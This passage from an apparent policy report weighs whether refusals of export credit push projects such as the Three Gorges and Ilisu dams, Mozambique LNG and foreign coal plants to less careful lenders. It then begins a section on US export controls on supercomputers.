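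How much the United States lost is uncertain. Caterpillar, Rotec and Voith Hydro claimed before the decision that a refusal would cost them $500 million in contracts. But the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Could Find Itself Up a River Without a Stake* reported that Caterpillar had already sold China most of the earthmoving equipment at the site for cash. Credit mattered for the turbines and generators, which cost far more and which China wanted to pay for over decades. Competitors took whatever part of that order American factories would have won with EXIM's help, so the displacement rate for those sales was 1.

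### What the replacement lenders checked

The replacement lenders were less careful about environmental and social review, at least in their formal rules. None of the Canadian, French or German agencies had an environmental policy when China awarded the turbine contracts.

They may still have asked questions. In July 1996 the German government told members of parliament that, like EXIM, it wanted detailed information about the dam, but that the two governments decided independently. In its answer, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Hermes-Bürgschaften für den Drei-Schluchten-Staudamm in China* (1996), it withheld details of the German applications on grounds of business secrecy. By early November it had granted the guarantees, and nobody outside the government could tell whether it had received the information that China never gave EXIM.

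Japan's experience suggests that a careful lender could lose business. Its export-import bank, Jexim, did a long environmental and social review for a Japanese group bidding for the turbines. In December 1996 it made only a "preliminary offer", not a firm commitment to lend. The group won nothing, and a Jexim spokesman told Lowenstein that China had felt it lacked commitment. But China may have had other reasons. The Japanese companies were reportedly reluctant to hand over all their technology. A Japanese banker also expected loans of 12 to 15 years, whereas the German package ran for 17 and 21 years, with no repayments for the first nine.

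### Whether the refusal changed the dam

EXIM's refusal does not seem to have raised the cost of the project. The State Development Bank boasted that the German loans were cheaper and longer than any it had raised before. China also did not depend heavily on foreign money. It planned to borrow about 40 billion yuan abroad, or 16 per cent of an estimated cost of 250 billion, and to raise 103 billion from a levy on electricity bills. If every foreign agency had refused, China would probably have found the turbines harder to replace than the money.

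There is no sign of a delay either. Engineers first closed the dam's sluice gates in June 2003, and the reservoir began to fill. China resettled the population, removed relics and built water treatment plants upstream, although GAO notes that people disputed the results. The resettlement began in 1995, before EXIM refused, so the refusal can't have prompted it.

EXIM might have achieved more by lending on strict conditions, but its influence would have been small. American companies were competing for part of a $1 billion order in a project that cost at least $30 billion, and China could have given the whole order to firms whose governments asked for less. The refusal therefore mainly cost American exporters sales and did little additional harm to the people along the Yangtze.

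### From rivalry to a common standard

The lost sales gave the United States a reason to make other countries' agencies adopt similar rules. Environmental groups wanted the same thing. In Environmental Defense Fund's *35 Environmental Organizations Condemn German Export Financing for China's Three Gorges Dam* (1996), Bruce Rich warned that Germany's decision would encourage agencies everywhere to ignore even minimal environmental and human rights criteria. *Exportrisikogarantie betr. Drei-Schluchten-Projekt in China* (1997), a resolution put to the Landrat des Kantons Basel-Landschaft, a Swiss cantonal parliament, demanded reform of the law on export guarantees.

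GAO found that the strongest business support for common rules came from firms that made their products only in the United States and so could use only EXIM. Multinationals such as General Electric could turn to other export credit agencies. Some exporters began to advocate stricter rules abroad because they could not follow the business when it moved there.

The Group of Eight, a club of large industrial countries, called for common environmental guidelines in 1997. Two years later, members of the OECD's working party on export credit agreed to share information about large projects. One aim, according to Knigge, Görlach and colleagues in *The Use of Environmental and Social Criteria in Export Credit Agencies’ Practices*, was to stop a project that one agency had declined on environmental grounds from getting support from another, as Three Gorges had.

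The negotiations over a full set of rules were harder. The United States wanted all agencies to apply one set of technical standards, such as limits on emissions, and to publish environmental information before they decided on a project. Most others wanted more freedom. Canada's agency had planned to publish information in advance, but it feared that its exporters would lose business and dropped the plan when it became clear that the common rules would not require its competitors to do the same.

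In November 2001 the United States blocked the draft, which it considered too weak. The other members decided to apply it voluntarily from January 2002. GAO reports that Turkey made an exception for a provision on places important to ethnic groups. Turkey was then planning a dam that would flood Kurdish settlements. Britain's trade minister, Baroness Symons, regretted the American and Turkish positions but called the agreement a sound starting point, according to edie's *Nations agree on environmental standards for exports*. The OECD's governing council formally adopted the Common Approaches in December 2003, and the OECD has revised them three times since.

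Even the voluntary version changed what agencies did. Belgium, Greece, Hungary and Portugal, which had no environmental review before it, began to hire or train staff and write procedures. Knigge and colleagues compared nine agencies and found that impact assessments for the riskiest projects had become a firm part of their lending, which they had not been in the late 1990s.

Three Gorges was one of several causes of the push for common rules. EXIM had adopted its guidelines in 1995 because Congress had changed its charter, and those guidelines would have put American exporters at a disadvantage even without the dam. GAO also names an oil pipeline in Chad and Cameroon and a gas field in Peru among the projects that drew campaigners' attention. But the dam was the most prominent case in which one agency refused and others lent, and it helped exporters and environmentalists argue for common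 rules.

This history complicates the break-even calculation, because measuring only the harm in 1997 would miss a later gain. The turbine order moved that year to agencies with weaker rules, but competition over such orders helped produce a standard that made the next replacement more careful. The gain took about seven years and was limited to countries that joined the OECD agreement.

### Ilisu: two European withdrawals

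The Ilisu dam stands on the Tigris in south-eastern Turkey, about 65 kilometres from Iraq and Syria. Plans for the 1,200 MW project involved flooding more than 80 villages and hamlets and much of the ancient town of Hasankeyf. At least 55,000 people would lose their homes, according to Amnesty International's *Governments withdraw financial support for Ilisu dam in Turkey*. Iraq objected because the dam could reduce its water supply.

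Turkey first sought private finance for the Ilisu dam in 1996, after the World Bank was unwilling to fund it. The companies it chose asked export credit agencies in nine countries for support, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, according to the Carnegie Council. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland granted the companies a guarantee of 470 million Swiss francs. The group fell apart around 2002, before most of the agencies had to refuse support. Scientific American's *Europe nixes controversial Turkish dam once again* attributes the collapse to humanitarian and environmental concerns.

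The Austrian firm VA Tech Hydro assembled a second group in 2006. This time Germany, Austria and Switzerland set about 150 conditions before giving final approval in March 2007. The conditions covered the environment, resettlement, cultural heritage and relations with downstream countries, and the three governments wanted the project to meet World Bank standards (NZZ, 2007). Switzerland's share was now about 225 million francs. *Government looks to China as Europe suspends funding for Ilisu dam* (Harris, 2009) reports that the guarantees totalled €450 million for a dam that would cost €1.2 billion, though Scientific American puts the cost at €2 billion. The agencies therefore covered about a fifth to two-fifths of the cost and had far more influence than EXIM could have had over Three Gorges.

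At the end of 2008 the agencies ordered their suppliers to stop work for 180 days because Turkey was not meeting the conditions. When the period ended in July 2009, they acknowledged "some significant improvements" but withdrew, Water Power Magazine reported. The improvements suggest that Turkey responded to the threat of losing the guarantees while it could still keep them. But the threat had limits, since Turkey preferred to lose the guarantees rather than do everything the agencies required.

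The campaign group CounterCurrent (2009) announced that Turkey's attempts to build the dam had failed for the second time. Harris reported that Turkey had already looked to China for help in February, but in the end it used domestic money. The lenders had changed, but the project stayed in Turkey and kept a major supplier. Andritz, an Austrian company that had taken over VA Tech Hydro, stayed on to supply the turbines.

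Unlike at Three Gorges, no other OECD agency publicly took over the Ilisu guarantees. The Common Approaches were supposed to achieve this, but the outcome is weak evidence that they did, because other factors could also explain it. The three agencies acted together, several others had already seen the first group collapse, and Turkey had domestic banks that could lend.

### Resettlement and heritage after the withdrawal

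Before July 2009 Turkey had promised the agencies that it would provide compensation, a comprehensive resettlement scheme and measures to reduce the damage, according to Amnesty International UK. The agencies could withhold their support if Turkey broke its promise, and they did. Afterwards Turkey answered only to its own laws and courts. It accepted most of the Common Approaches, but these apply to the export credit that a country gives, so they placed no duty on Turkish banks financing a dam at home.

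After the export credit was withdrawn, Turkey still built new housing for Hasankeyf's residents and moved several monuments, including the fifteenth-century tomb of Zeynel Bey, to a park near the new settlement. Moving monuments had been part of the plans before 2009. The reservoir flooded the rest of the old town. Some heritage measures therefore survived on paper, but without outside checks. Losing those checks matters most for resettlement, because the quality of the land, compensation and jobs offered is harder to see than whether a monument has been moved.

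Ilisu's new funders were therefore less careful about environmental and social review. It is less certain that they made the outcome worse. The export credit agencies left because Turkey was already failing to meet their conditions, so the outcome should be compared with a dam that only partly met them. If the agencies had stayed, they could have kept pressing Turkey to do more, but they would have had to accept breaches of their own contract.

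Amnesty International defended the withdrawal on different grounds, arguing that the three governments and their companies would otherwise have risked complicity in human rights violations. This argument concerns what a government takes part in, so it holds even if the displacement rate is 1 and the dam goes ahead unchanged. Someone who cares only about the people on the Tigris would instead ask whether the agencies could have protected more of them by staying.

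The withdrawal may have delayed the dam. According to Shine, the plan in 2009 was to finish in 2013, but Turkey did not begin to fill the reservoir until 2019 and produced its first electricity in 2020. Lawsuits and attacks by Kurdish militants also interrupted the work, so the loss of export credit can explain only part of the seven-year delay. There is stronger evidence that the collapse of the first group mattered, because it was followed by a gap of about four years and then by an offer with about 150 conditions.

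### Mozambique LNG: a partial withdrawal

Mozambique LNG is a $20 billion project, led by the French company TotalEnergies, to liquefy offshore gas for export by ship. In 2020 EXIM agreed to lend $4.7 billion, Britain's agency promised $1.15 billion in loans and guarantees, and the Dutch agency offered insurance for somewhat over $1 billion. Commercial banks and several other countries' agencies also joined.

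Islamist insurgents attacked the nearby town of Palma in March 2021, and TotalEnergies halted construction for more than four years. Journalists later reported allegations that soldiers guarding the site had killed civilians in the summer of 2021, but TotalEnergies said it had found nothing to corroborate them. The halt let the lenders reconsider. EXIM's board approved its loan again in March 2025. The British government withdrew that December, saying the risks had increased since 2020, and Dutch support ended at the same time. Britain had promised its support before it adopted a general limit on public finance for fossil fuels abroad, so its withdrawal was specific to this project.

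TotalEnergies and its partners replaced the British and Dutch support with their own capital and announced a full restart in January 2026, with the first gas due in 2029. The insurgency caused the years of delay. The withdrawals came when about 40 per cent of the work was done, too late to have much influence on the design.

Losing the export credit probably made the project more expensive for its owners, because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders with a government guarantee. As an invented example, suppose the owners want 12 per cent a year and the guaranteed loans would have cost 6. Replacing $2 billion of loans with their own money would then cost them an extra $120 million a year. A company with large reserves might accept that loss to keep a $20 billion project moving, but a small developer could not.

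The owners of Mozambique LNG replaced the British and Dutch financing with their own money, so the project did not need a less careful lender. That money came without a new environmental or human-rights review, but EXIM and the other remaining agencies could still enforce the conditions of their own loans. Britain and the Netherlands lost their say over how the project treats people in the area. Outside supervision fell overall, but by much less than at Ilisu, where all the foreign agencies left.

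### Refusals that leave no trace

All three projects survived the loss of export credit, but that doesn't show that refusals never stop a project. These cases are famous partly because they went ahead. Journalists and researchers will study a dam for decades if it floods a valley after a lender has refused it, but they are much less likely to learn of a plan that the sponsor dropped after a discouraging phone call, since there is no site to visit and often no document.

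An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose agencies reject 20 projects of equal size. Twelve are abandoned with little publicity and eight find other funding, and three of those eight become well known. Someone who knows only those three will estimate a displacement rate of 1, although the true rate is 0.4.

Few refusals are visible in EXIM's records from its first years of environmental review. According to GAO, EXIM approved 223 long-term transactions after a full or medium review between October 1995 and May 2003. By the end of August 2003, it had formally denied only one final application on environmental grounds. That count excludes Three Gorges, which EXIM turned down at an earlier stage. Several companies told GAO that they asked EXIM informally whether environmental issues would be a problem and might not apply if they expected them to be.

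The one formal denial also involved a project that was hard to stop. In August 2003 EXIM's board voted two to one against the Camisea gas project in Peru, which crossed the territory of isolated indigenous peoples and planned a plant beside a marine reserve. The sponsors had already built about 60 per cent of it by February. Owners who are refused a loan at that stage have a strong reason to find the rest of the money elsewhere. A refusal before construction, when a sponsor has spent little, should stop more projects but is also less likely to become public.

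Projects that seem abandoned can be revived. Knigge and colleagues listed two controversial dams as on hold, the first version of Ilisu and the Bujagali dam in Uganda. They thought campaigners' opposition had probably contributed to the companies' decisions to stop. A study from 2003 would have counted both as successes. Other sponsors later revived Bujagali with finance from the World Bank and other public lenders, and it began operating in 2012. These lenders had their own environmental and social standards, so the project did not escape review.

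Calculating a reliable displacement rate would require a list of every project that approached an agency, including informal inquiries, and a record of what happened to each over 15 years or more. The list would also have to include projects that changed to avoid a refusal. For example, the operator of one Chinese coal-fired power station agreed to run its pollution filter at a higher efficiency because the plant would otherwise have exceeded EXIM's limit on particles. EXIM then supported the plant, so it appears in the records as an ordinary approval.

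## The limits on export credit for coal power

Individual refusals are hard to count because dropped projects leave few records. A rule that covers a whole class of projects gives better evidence, since researchers can compare total lending before and after it. Coal power is the largest such case in export credit. OECD countries restricted their support for coal plants in 2017 and almost ended it in 2021, but China, the largest public lender, did not join their agreement. Critics warned that buyers would borrow from China instead and build less efficient plants.

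### The rules of 2015 and 2021

The United States announced in 2013 that it would end public financing for most new coal plants abroad. Seven European countries and several development banks, including the World Bank, adopted similar policies (Ueno, Yanagi and Nakano, *Quantifying Chinese Public Financing for Foreign Coal Power Plants*, 2014). The United States, Britain and the Netherlands then proposed an OECD limit that new coal plants could meet in practice only with carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust for storage or use.

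Members of the OECD Arrangement agreed to weaker limits in November 2015. In *OECD reached agreement on officially supported export credits on coal-fired power plants*, a statement from Finland's export credit agency, Finnvera, the chairman of the talks described "two years of intense negotiations".

The 2015 rule depends on the size of each generating unit and on its efficiency. A coal plant boils water and drives a turbine with the steam. Hotter steam at higher pressure yields more electricity per tonne of coal, and engineers call plants subcritical, supercritical or ultra-supercritical accordingly. An ultra-supercritical unit needs steam above 240 bar and at least 593°C. The OECD's *Sector Understanding on Export Credits for Coal-Fired Electricity Generation Projects* (2015) sets these maximum repayment periods:

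| Type of unit, or its CO₂ per kilowatt-hour | Above 500 MW | 300 to 500 MW | Below 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-supercritical, or under 750 g | 12 years | 12 years | 12 years |
| Supercritical, or 750 to 850 g | No support | 10 years, poorer countries only | 10 years, poorer countries only |
| Subcritical, or over 850 g | No support | No support | 10 years, poorer countries only |

"Poorer countries" are those that qualify for the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. For supercritical units, the rule adds every country where no more than 90 per cent of people have electricity. That exception covered almost all of Africa as well as India, Indonesia, Pakistan and the Philippines, according to World Coal's *OECD restricts export credits for coal-fired power plants*. Isolated places such as islands could also qualify. In every case the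 agency had to show that someone had studied lower-carbon alternatives and found them unworkable.

The rule took effect on 1 January 2017, but it exempted projects that had already finished their technical and environmental studies and asked for bids. The magazine Trade Finance (2017) reported that a 300 MW expansion of the Morupule plant in Botswana went ahead that year with Japanese and Korean support because the parties had agreed the deal earlier.

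The OECD estimated that more than two thirds of the coal power projects its members' agencies supported between 2003 and 2013 would have been ineligible under the new rule. That figure overstates how many projects the rule would stop. A buyer who wanted a 600 MW supercritical unit could no longer get credit for it, but could still get 12 years of credit for an ultra-supercritical unit of the same size. A buyer who switched could still build the plant with the same lender. Encouraging this switch was one purpose of the rule.

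On 22 October 2021 the members went much further and agreed to end export credit and tied aid (aid that the recipient must spend on the donor's goods) for new coal plants without working carbon capture. For existing plants, they may support only equipment that reduces pollution or captures carbon, and pollution equipment must not extend the plant's life or capacity (OECD, 2021). The ban took effect on 1 November 2021, according to the OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026). The ban does not cover coal mines or their infrastructure, an omission that campaigners criticised in Friends of the Earth's *New OECD Coal Financing Restrictions Represent Weak Progress*.

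### The prediction that China would take over

Ueno, Yanagi and Nakano made the most detailed case against restricting coal finance. Chinese banks rarely publish their loans, so the researchers searched news reports and official statements for each combination of borrowing country and Chinese lender. They checked the results against a commercial database of power plants with Chinese boilers or turbines. They counted only new plants with a signed financing agreement.

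The search found at least $13.1 billion of Chinese loans, guarantees and insurance between 2007 and 2013. That was 41 per cent of the public coal finance from the six countries compared. Japan provided 24 per cent, South Korea 13.5, Germany 11.5, France 5.4 and the United States 4.6.

Ueno and colleagues argued that China could easily do more. Its three main state-owned manufacturers could each produce equipment for about 30 GW of plants a year, but China added only 36.5 GW of thermal power at home in 2013, down from 62.4 GW in 2011. Its two export credit agencies had also increased their credit from $31.1 billion in 2010 to $45.5 billion in 2013. China's boiler makers had spare capacity, unlike Huawei, which had more domestic orders for AI chips than it could fill. Coal power was therefore one of the likelier places to find high displacement.

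These figures show that China had the means to replace other lenders, but not how often it did. Some plants had support from both Chinese and Western lenders. The Sasan plant in India received about $1.1 billion from Chinese institutions and nearly $1 billion from EXIM. At Morupule, Sinosure had backed an earlier set of units in 2009, before Japan and Korea supported the expansion. A list of Chinese-financed plants therefore includes some that Western agencies had never refused.

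### Lending after 2017

If China had replaced OECD lenders on a large scale, its coal lending should have risen after the 2015 rule took effect, or at least fallen less than it otherwise would have. *Globalization as Domestic Adjustment* (Kong and Gallagher, 2019) uses Boston University's data on China's two state policy banks, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China. Their lending for coal power rose from $86 million in 2002 to $3.1 billion in 2008 and peaked at $7.4 billion in 2015. By 2018, the second year of the OECD rule, it had fallen to about $3.6 billion.

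Chinese lending probably would not have fallen to half its peak if many buyers refused by OECD lenders had turned to Chinese banks. But a few large loans can change an annual total. Ueno and colleagues attribute an earlier peak, in 2009, to the many contracts Indonesia awarded to Chinese companies that year. Chinese lending might also have fallen further if OECD lenders had not restricted their own loans.

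Chinese financing for coal power peaked in 2015, two years after the American and World Bank limits, and some of it may have replaced Western loans. Kong and Gallagher list the West's withdrawal among the reasons borrowers turned to China, but they do not estimate its effect and leave the borrowers' side to a separate study.

Japan and South Korea had provided nearly two thirds of the coal finance that Ueno and colleagues attributed to OECD countries, and both continued lending after 2017. They actively backed coal in countries such as Vietnam until late 2021, according to *US Exim opens door to overseas coal-fired power*, an article in the trade finance magazine GTR. Friends of the Earth (2018) reported that the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) was considering financing the Vung Ang 2 plant in Vietnam. The rule therefore took less business from OECD lenders than the two-thirds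 estimate suggests, and left less for China to finance.

Campaigners suspected Japan and Korea of breaking the rule, and NRDC's *Are Japan and Korea Violating the OECD Agreement on Coal?* called for the OECD to investigate. A loan signed after January 2017 does not by itself prove a breach, because the exemption for older projects allowed some inefficient plants to receive export credit for years.

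Researchers cannot calculate a displacement rate from these lending totals, but they could use the design of the rule to estimate one. They could list the coal plants already planned at the end of 2016 and compare designs that lost access to OECD credit, such as 600 MW supercritical units, with those that kept it, such as 600 MW ultra-supercritical units.

Suppose 40 plants are eligible under the rule and 40 are not, and OECD agencies would have financed 20 in each group without it. Under the rule, they finance 20 eligible plants and no ineligible ones, while China finances 10 eligible plants and 16 ineligible ones. If the groups are otherwise alike, China's six additional ineligible plants replace six of the 20 that lost OECD financing, a displacement rate of 0.3. Researchers would have to classify each plant by its original design, because a plant would otherwise change groups if its buyer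 switched to a better boiler.

### What drove Chinese lending

Kong and Gallagher attribute the growth of Chinese coal finance mainly to conditions inside China. The country's coal consumption fell by about 1.2 per cent a year between 2013 and 2017, partly because the government wanted a cleaner economy, so power companies and equipment makers needed other customers. Loans from China's policy banks let foreign governments buy from these companies, which kept Chinese factories and engineers in work.

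On this account, much of the lending would have happened whatever the OECD did. China's coal loans had also grown for about a decade before the American policy of 2013. Its policy banks lent more than $52 billion to 20 countries between 2002 and 2018, over two thirds of it to Vietnam, Indonesia, India, Pakistan and South Africa.

The total amount of Chinese coal finance is uncertain. For 2007 to 2015, the Boston University data give $39 billion, almost 60 per cent more than two campaign groups estimated for the same period and about three times the minimum that Ueno and colleagues found for a period two years shorter. A larger Chinese share would mean that OECD countries had less control over total coal finance than they thought, but not that each of their refusals led to another Chinese loan.

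### How much dirtier were the replacements?

Ueno and colleagues also warned that a switch to China could increase emissions, because Chinese manufacturers sold less efficient plants. Supercritical and ultra-supercritical units made up 35 per cent of the capacity they supplied to other Asian developing countries after 2007, compared with 62 per cent for Japanese manufacturers. The gap was smaller among publicly financed projects, where the shares were 43 and 65 per cent.

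The Japanese government relied on this research to defend its coal finance, according to Kiko Network (2015), a Japanese environmental group. Kiko Network replied that the type of boiler makes little difference to the climate. It cited an engineering study for the US Environmental Protection Agency that modelled new 600 MW plants burning the same coal. The subcritical plant turned 36.68 per cent of the coal's energy into electricity, the supercritical one 37.84 per cent and the ultra-supercritical one 38.45 per cent.

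Carbon emissions per unit of electricity fall in proportion as efficiency rises, so in the break-even model the threshold is the replacement plant's efficiency divided by that of the OECD-backed plant:

| Plant with OECD credit | Replacement | Extra CO₂ per unit of electricity | Break-even displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-supercritical | Subcritical | 4.8% | 0.95 |
| Supercritical | Subcritical | 3.2% | 0.97 |
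| Average Japanese export to Asia | Average Chinese export to Asia | About 1% | 0.99 |

The last row combines the efficiencies with the manufacturers' shares and treats every unit above subcritical as supercritical. It probably understates the gap, because Ueno and colleagues found that Chinese supercritical boilers in India ran at lower steam temperatures than Japanese and Korean ones. Differences in coal, age and maintenance also make real plants vary more than modelled ones. If the OECD-backed plant emitted 740 grams per kilowatt-hour and its replacement 900, the break-even rate would be 0.82.

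The model counts no emissions from an abandoned plant, although the country may burn gas instead. If every buyer who gives up coal builds a gas plant with half the emissions of the OECD-backed coal plant, the break-even displacement rate for replacing an ultra-supercritical coal plant with a subcritical one is (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1.048 − 0.5), or 0.91. The restriction would then increase emissions only if nearly all the refused coal plants still went ahead with Chinese money. The objection looks much stronger if the aim was to cut emissions substantially, because at a displacement rate of 0.8, four in five of the refused plants would still be built.

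Local air pollution could give a different result. Dust and sulphur emissions depend largely on a plant's filters and scrubbers (equipment that washes sulphur out of the exhaust), so a subcritical plant with this equipment can be cleaner for its neighbours than an ultra-supercritical plant without it. OECD agencies had to review large projects under the Common Approaches, and EXIM's limit on particles had once led a Chinese plant to filter its exhaust better. China's policy banks had no duty to apply those standards. If the plants they financed emitted twice as much dust, the limits on export credit would increase total dust emissions at any displacement rate above 0.5. Testing this would require measured emissions from plants with each type of lender, because boiler efficiency is a poor guide to dust and sulphur emissions.

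### When China left as well

In September 2021, President Xi Jinping told the United Nations that China would build no new coal power projects abroad. The OECD members agreed their own ban a month later. Ueno and colleagues had feared that OECD lenders would withdraw while China kept financing coal plants. That never happened, because OECD agencies could still finance the most efficient plants until their ban, and by then China had also promised to stop.

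China appears to have kept its promise on new funding. *No New Coal*, from Boston University's Global Development Policy Center, tracks power plants abroad with Chinese loans or investment and found no new coal funding in 2022 or 2023. However, 8 GW of coal plants from earlier deals began operating in those two years, and another 9 GW, or 19 per cent of the capacity China had yet to complete, was still planned or under construction.

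The 9 GW includes projects that may never be built, so not all of it should be counted as a failure of the pledge. The absence of new Chinese money also does not prove that every other planned plant was cancelled. If an Indonesian state bank took over a plant that a Chinese bank had dropped, the plant could disappear from data on Chinese finance and still be built. A London banker told Trade Finance in 2017 that future coal plants outside the OECD system were more likely to be "directly state funded" than to receive export credit.

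There is evidence that many buyers had lost interest before China left. Christoph Nedopil, an economist then at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in *Science* that China left mainly for economic reasons. Xie reports in *China's overseas coal exit fuelled by the bottom line, not green leadership* that, according to Nedopil, several countries had been reconsidering coal since 2019 because of its economic, environmental and social risks. Some suspended projects when weaker growth meant they expected to need less electricity.

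China's wider investment record supports this view. The Boston University Global Development Policy Center found that Chinese lenders and investors backed about 16 GW of power plants of all types a year between 2013 and 2019, but just under 5 GW in 2022 and 2023 together. A rough calculation can separate coal's decline from the general one. Coal makes up 36 per cent of the Chinese-backed capacity now operating. If it had the same share of new deals before the pandemic, China was backing about 5.8 GW of coal a year and 10.2 GW of everything else. Backing for other plants then fell by about three quarters, to 2.5 GW a year. At the same rate of decline, coal would have fallen to about 1.4 GW a year without any pledge.

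On those assumptions, roughly three quarters of the fall in coal matched the wider retreat, and the remaining quarter reflects the pledge or problems specific to coal. The estimate could be far off, because coal may have had a larger share of new deals at the peak of lending than it has of all operating plants.

Clean power did not make up for the lost coal capacity. Wind and solar made up over 68 per cent of the new capacity in 2022 and 2023, compared with nearly 13 per cent from 2000 to 2021, but renewables of all kinds came to only about 3 GW. The source of the money also changed. The two policy banks had financed 69 per cent of China's coal capacity abroad, while companies' own investments paid for almost all the wind and solar. A government that wanted a loan for a plant it would own therefore had fewer options.

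### Could private banks replace the public lenders?

The effect of these public limits depends partly on private banks. Ueno and colleagues dispute an estimate from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, that private lenders alone financed about 99 per cent of coal plants in middle-income countries between 2000 and 2010. They say the estimate appears to count only cheap loans from development banks as public finance, so a plant with a Japanese guarantee and a commercial loan would be classed as wholly private. They thought borrowers in countries with poor credit ratings, such as Vietnam at the time, would prefer Chinese public credit to private money alone.

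Private banks were also under pressure to leave coal. Alec Borisoff of the law firm Milbank told Trade Finance that it was dangerous to underestimate campaigners' influence and the reputational pressure many commercial banks felt over coal. That pressure could reduce displacement, because a bank that wants to avoid criticism is unlikely to take on a project that a public agency has just refused. The magazine also quoted a banker who saw "a certain stigma" even for credible export credit agencies.

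Restrictions on private banks can reduce coal lending or move it, depending on what they cover. When a bank bans loans to coal companies everywhere, those companies must find another bank. That may be slow, because a new lender has to learn about the company, and it becomes harder as more banks adopt similar bans. A tighter climate law in the bank's home country may make polluting companies there riskier borrowers, but it leaves the bank free to lend to similar companies in countries with weaker laws.

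Evidence that coal companies struggle to replace their banks is compatible with evidence that banks lend more abroad when climate policy tightens at home. Suppose a Dutch bank lends $100 million to a coal company in Poland and $100 million to a chemical company in the Netherlands. If the bank bans coal loans and the Polish company finds only $30 million elsewhere, coal lending falls by $70 million. If a new Dutch carbon tax makes the chemical company less profitable, the bank may move that $100 million to a chemical company in Turkey. Export credit limits resemble the coal ban more than the tax, because they apply to a project wherever it is.

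### Lending outside the Arrangement by its own members

A project that is refused export credit can also still get financing from the same country, and sometimes from the same agency. The OECD coal rules apply only to tied aid and to official export credits with a repayment period of at least two years, as the Austrian export credit agency OeKB (2021) notes. If the rules barred JBIC from financing the sale of a Japanese boiler to a plant in Vietnam, for example, they would not stop it from lending to a Japanese company that owns part of the plant.

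This route was already important before 2017. Oil Change International (2015), a campaign group, analysed a leaked OECD document that listed $12.8 billion of support for coal plants on Arrangement terms between 2003 and 2013, and at least $6.3 billion outside them. Rules on Arrangement credits would therefore not have covered about a third of the known support. Moving a loan outside the Arrangement could avoid an efficiency limit without making the lender's environmental review any less careful, because the same agency might still do it.

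EXIM divides such finance into investment support for a country's own companies abroad, untied loans that require no domestic goods, and "market window" loans on commercial terms. Across all sectors and countries, untied support rose from $11.9 billion in 2018 to $27.3 billion in 2023, then fell to $17 billion in 2025. Investment support fell from $92.2 billion in 2016 to $52.5 billion in 2025, mainly because EXIM could trace less Chinese support. The totals show no steady shift into these categories, but a few coal loans would barely change them.

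The Arrangement may govern only a small part of a country's support. Japan, for example, provided only $0.1 billion of tied export credit in 2025 but was the second-largest provider of investment support, after China. Some agencies also offer "semi-tied" loans, which are technically untied but are expected to benefit the lender's economy. Chen calls the growing use of instruments outside the Arrangement "leakage". Negotiators tried from 2012 to agree wider rules with China and other countries outside the OECD, but gave up in 2020.

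In May 2025 the board of the US Export-Import Bank (EXIM) removed the limits on coal power that the bank had adopted in 2013. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told Global Trade Review that EXIM was now the "only export credit agency in the world" open to financing coal power. EXIM's own guidelines may allow such financing, but the OECD ban was still in the January 2026 version of the Arrangement on export credits, to which the United States belongs. If EXIM lent despite the ban, or made a loan that falls outside it, it could become the less careful lender for a coal plant that Chinese and Japanese lenders had refused.

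OECD members are now debating similar limits on oil and gas. Opponents say that China and other outsiders would take the business. Max Schmidt, Ziqun Jia and Igor Shishlov (2025), in *Why all Export Credit Agencies need to be on board*, accept that this could happen but argue that OECD countries should act first and work with Sinosure and other agencies on common standards. Coal offers some support for that approach, because China stopped new funding for it within six years of the 2015 agreement. But if Nedopil is right that falling demand was the main reason, China may not do the same for gas while buyers still want it. Owners as rich as those of Mozambique LNG can also replace a lost public loan with their own money.

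## Earlier export controls on supercomputers and satellites

The controls on AI chips began only in October 2022, so it is too early to tell how long a foreign supplier will need to match the restricted products. Two older US controls have run long enough to judge. From 1984 the United States and Japan jointly restricted exports of supercomputers, and India responded by building its own. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its rules for weapons, and foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without the American parts those rules covered.

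### How two suppliers controlled supercomputers

The American company Cray Research released its first supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and the US government quickly recognised their military uses, as Johnston (1998) recounts in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*. By the early 1980s Japan could make them too, so if the US alone had refused a sale, the buyer might just have bought from a Japanese supplier.

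The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a declassified set of memos, describes the agreement that followed. In March 1984 US officials decided to approach Japan, then the only other country that made supercomputers. Japan agreed that both countries would sell them abroad only if the buyer kept out nationals of the countries, mostly communist, that the United States and its allies embargoed through a body called CoCom.

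The condition covered people as well as machines because officials saw no point in keeping a supercomputer out of a country whose scientists could use one elsewhere. Such scientists had already spent hundreds of hours on supercomputers in the United States, which had no ban of its own. By then, Japan had refused three dozen visa applications. According to the memos, it would be hard to keep Japan and West Germany in the partnership if the United States did not do the same. The National Science Foundation, which was funding university supercomputers, said there were already too many remote terminals to secure.

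Some countries outside the embargo could buy a supercomputer under strict safeguards. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* (1991) applies these safeguards to countries that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as India. The United States and Japan would consult each other before each sale to one of these countries. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), an audit of the computer controls, lists conditions a licence could impose. The buyer might have to limit who used the machine, let inspectors in at short notice to review the machine's programs, or accept remote electronic monitoring. According to The Next Platform, an IBM engineer in China became what he called "a supercomputer policeman", checking the log that each program left on a weather computer and reporting every quarter.

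By 1998 the Commerce Department no longer reviewed logs itself and left most of the monitoring to exporters. A visiting official could confirm that a computer was in the right building, but experts at the US nuclear laboratories told GAO that its calculations were easy to hide.

Johnston considers the system effective until the mid- to late 1980s. The machines were large, manufacturers made few of them, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help for years. In 1985 only 44 American-made supercomputers were outside the United States, not counting the Defense Department's. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a review of the controls, found few examples of embargoed countries covertly obtaining and using a supercomputer during the Cold War.

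American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced supercomputer export rules less strictly and sold in markets closed to American companies. If they were right, some business moved to Japan. The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* describes Japan's rules as equally strict, but the group campaigned for tight controls and had an interest in its account, as the manufacturers did in theirs.

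### India's Cray and the PARAM

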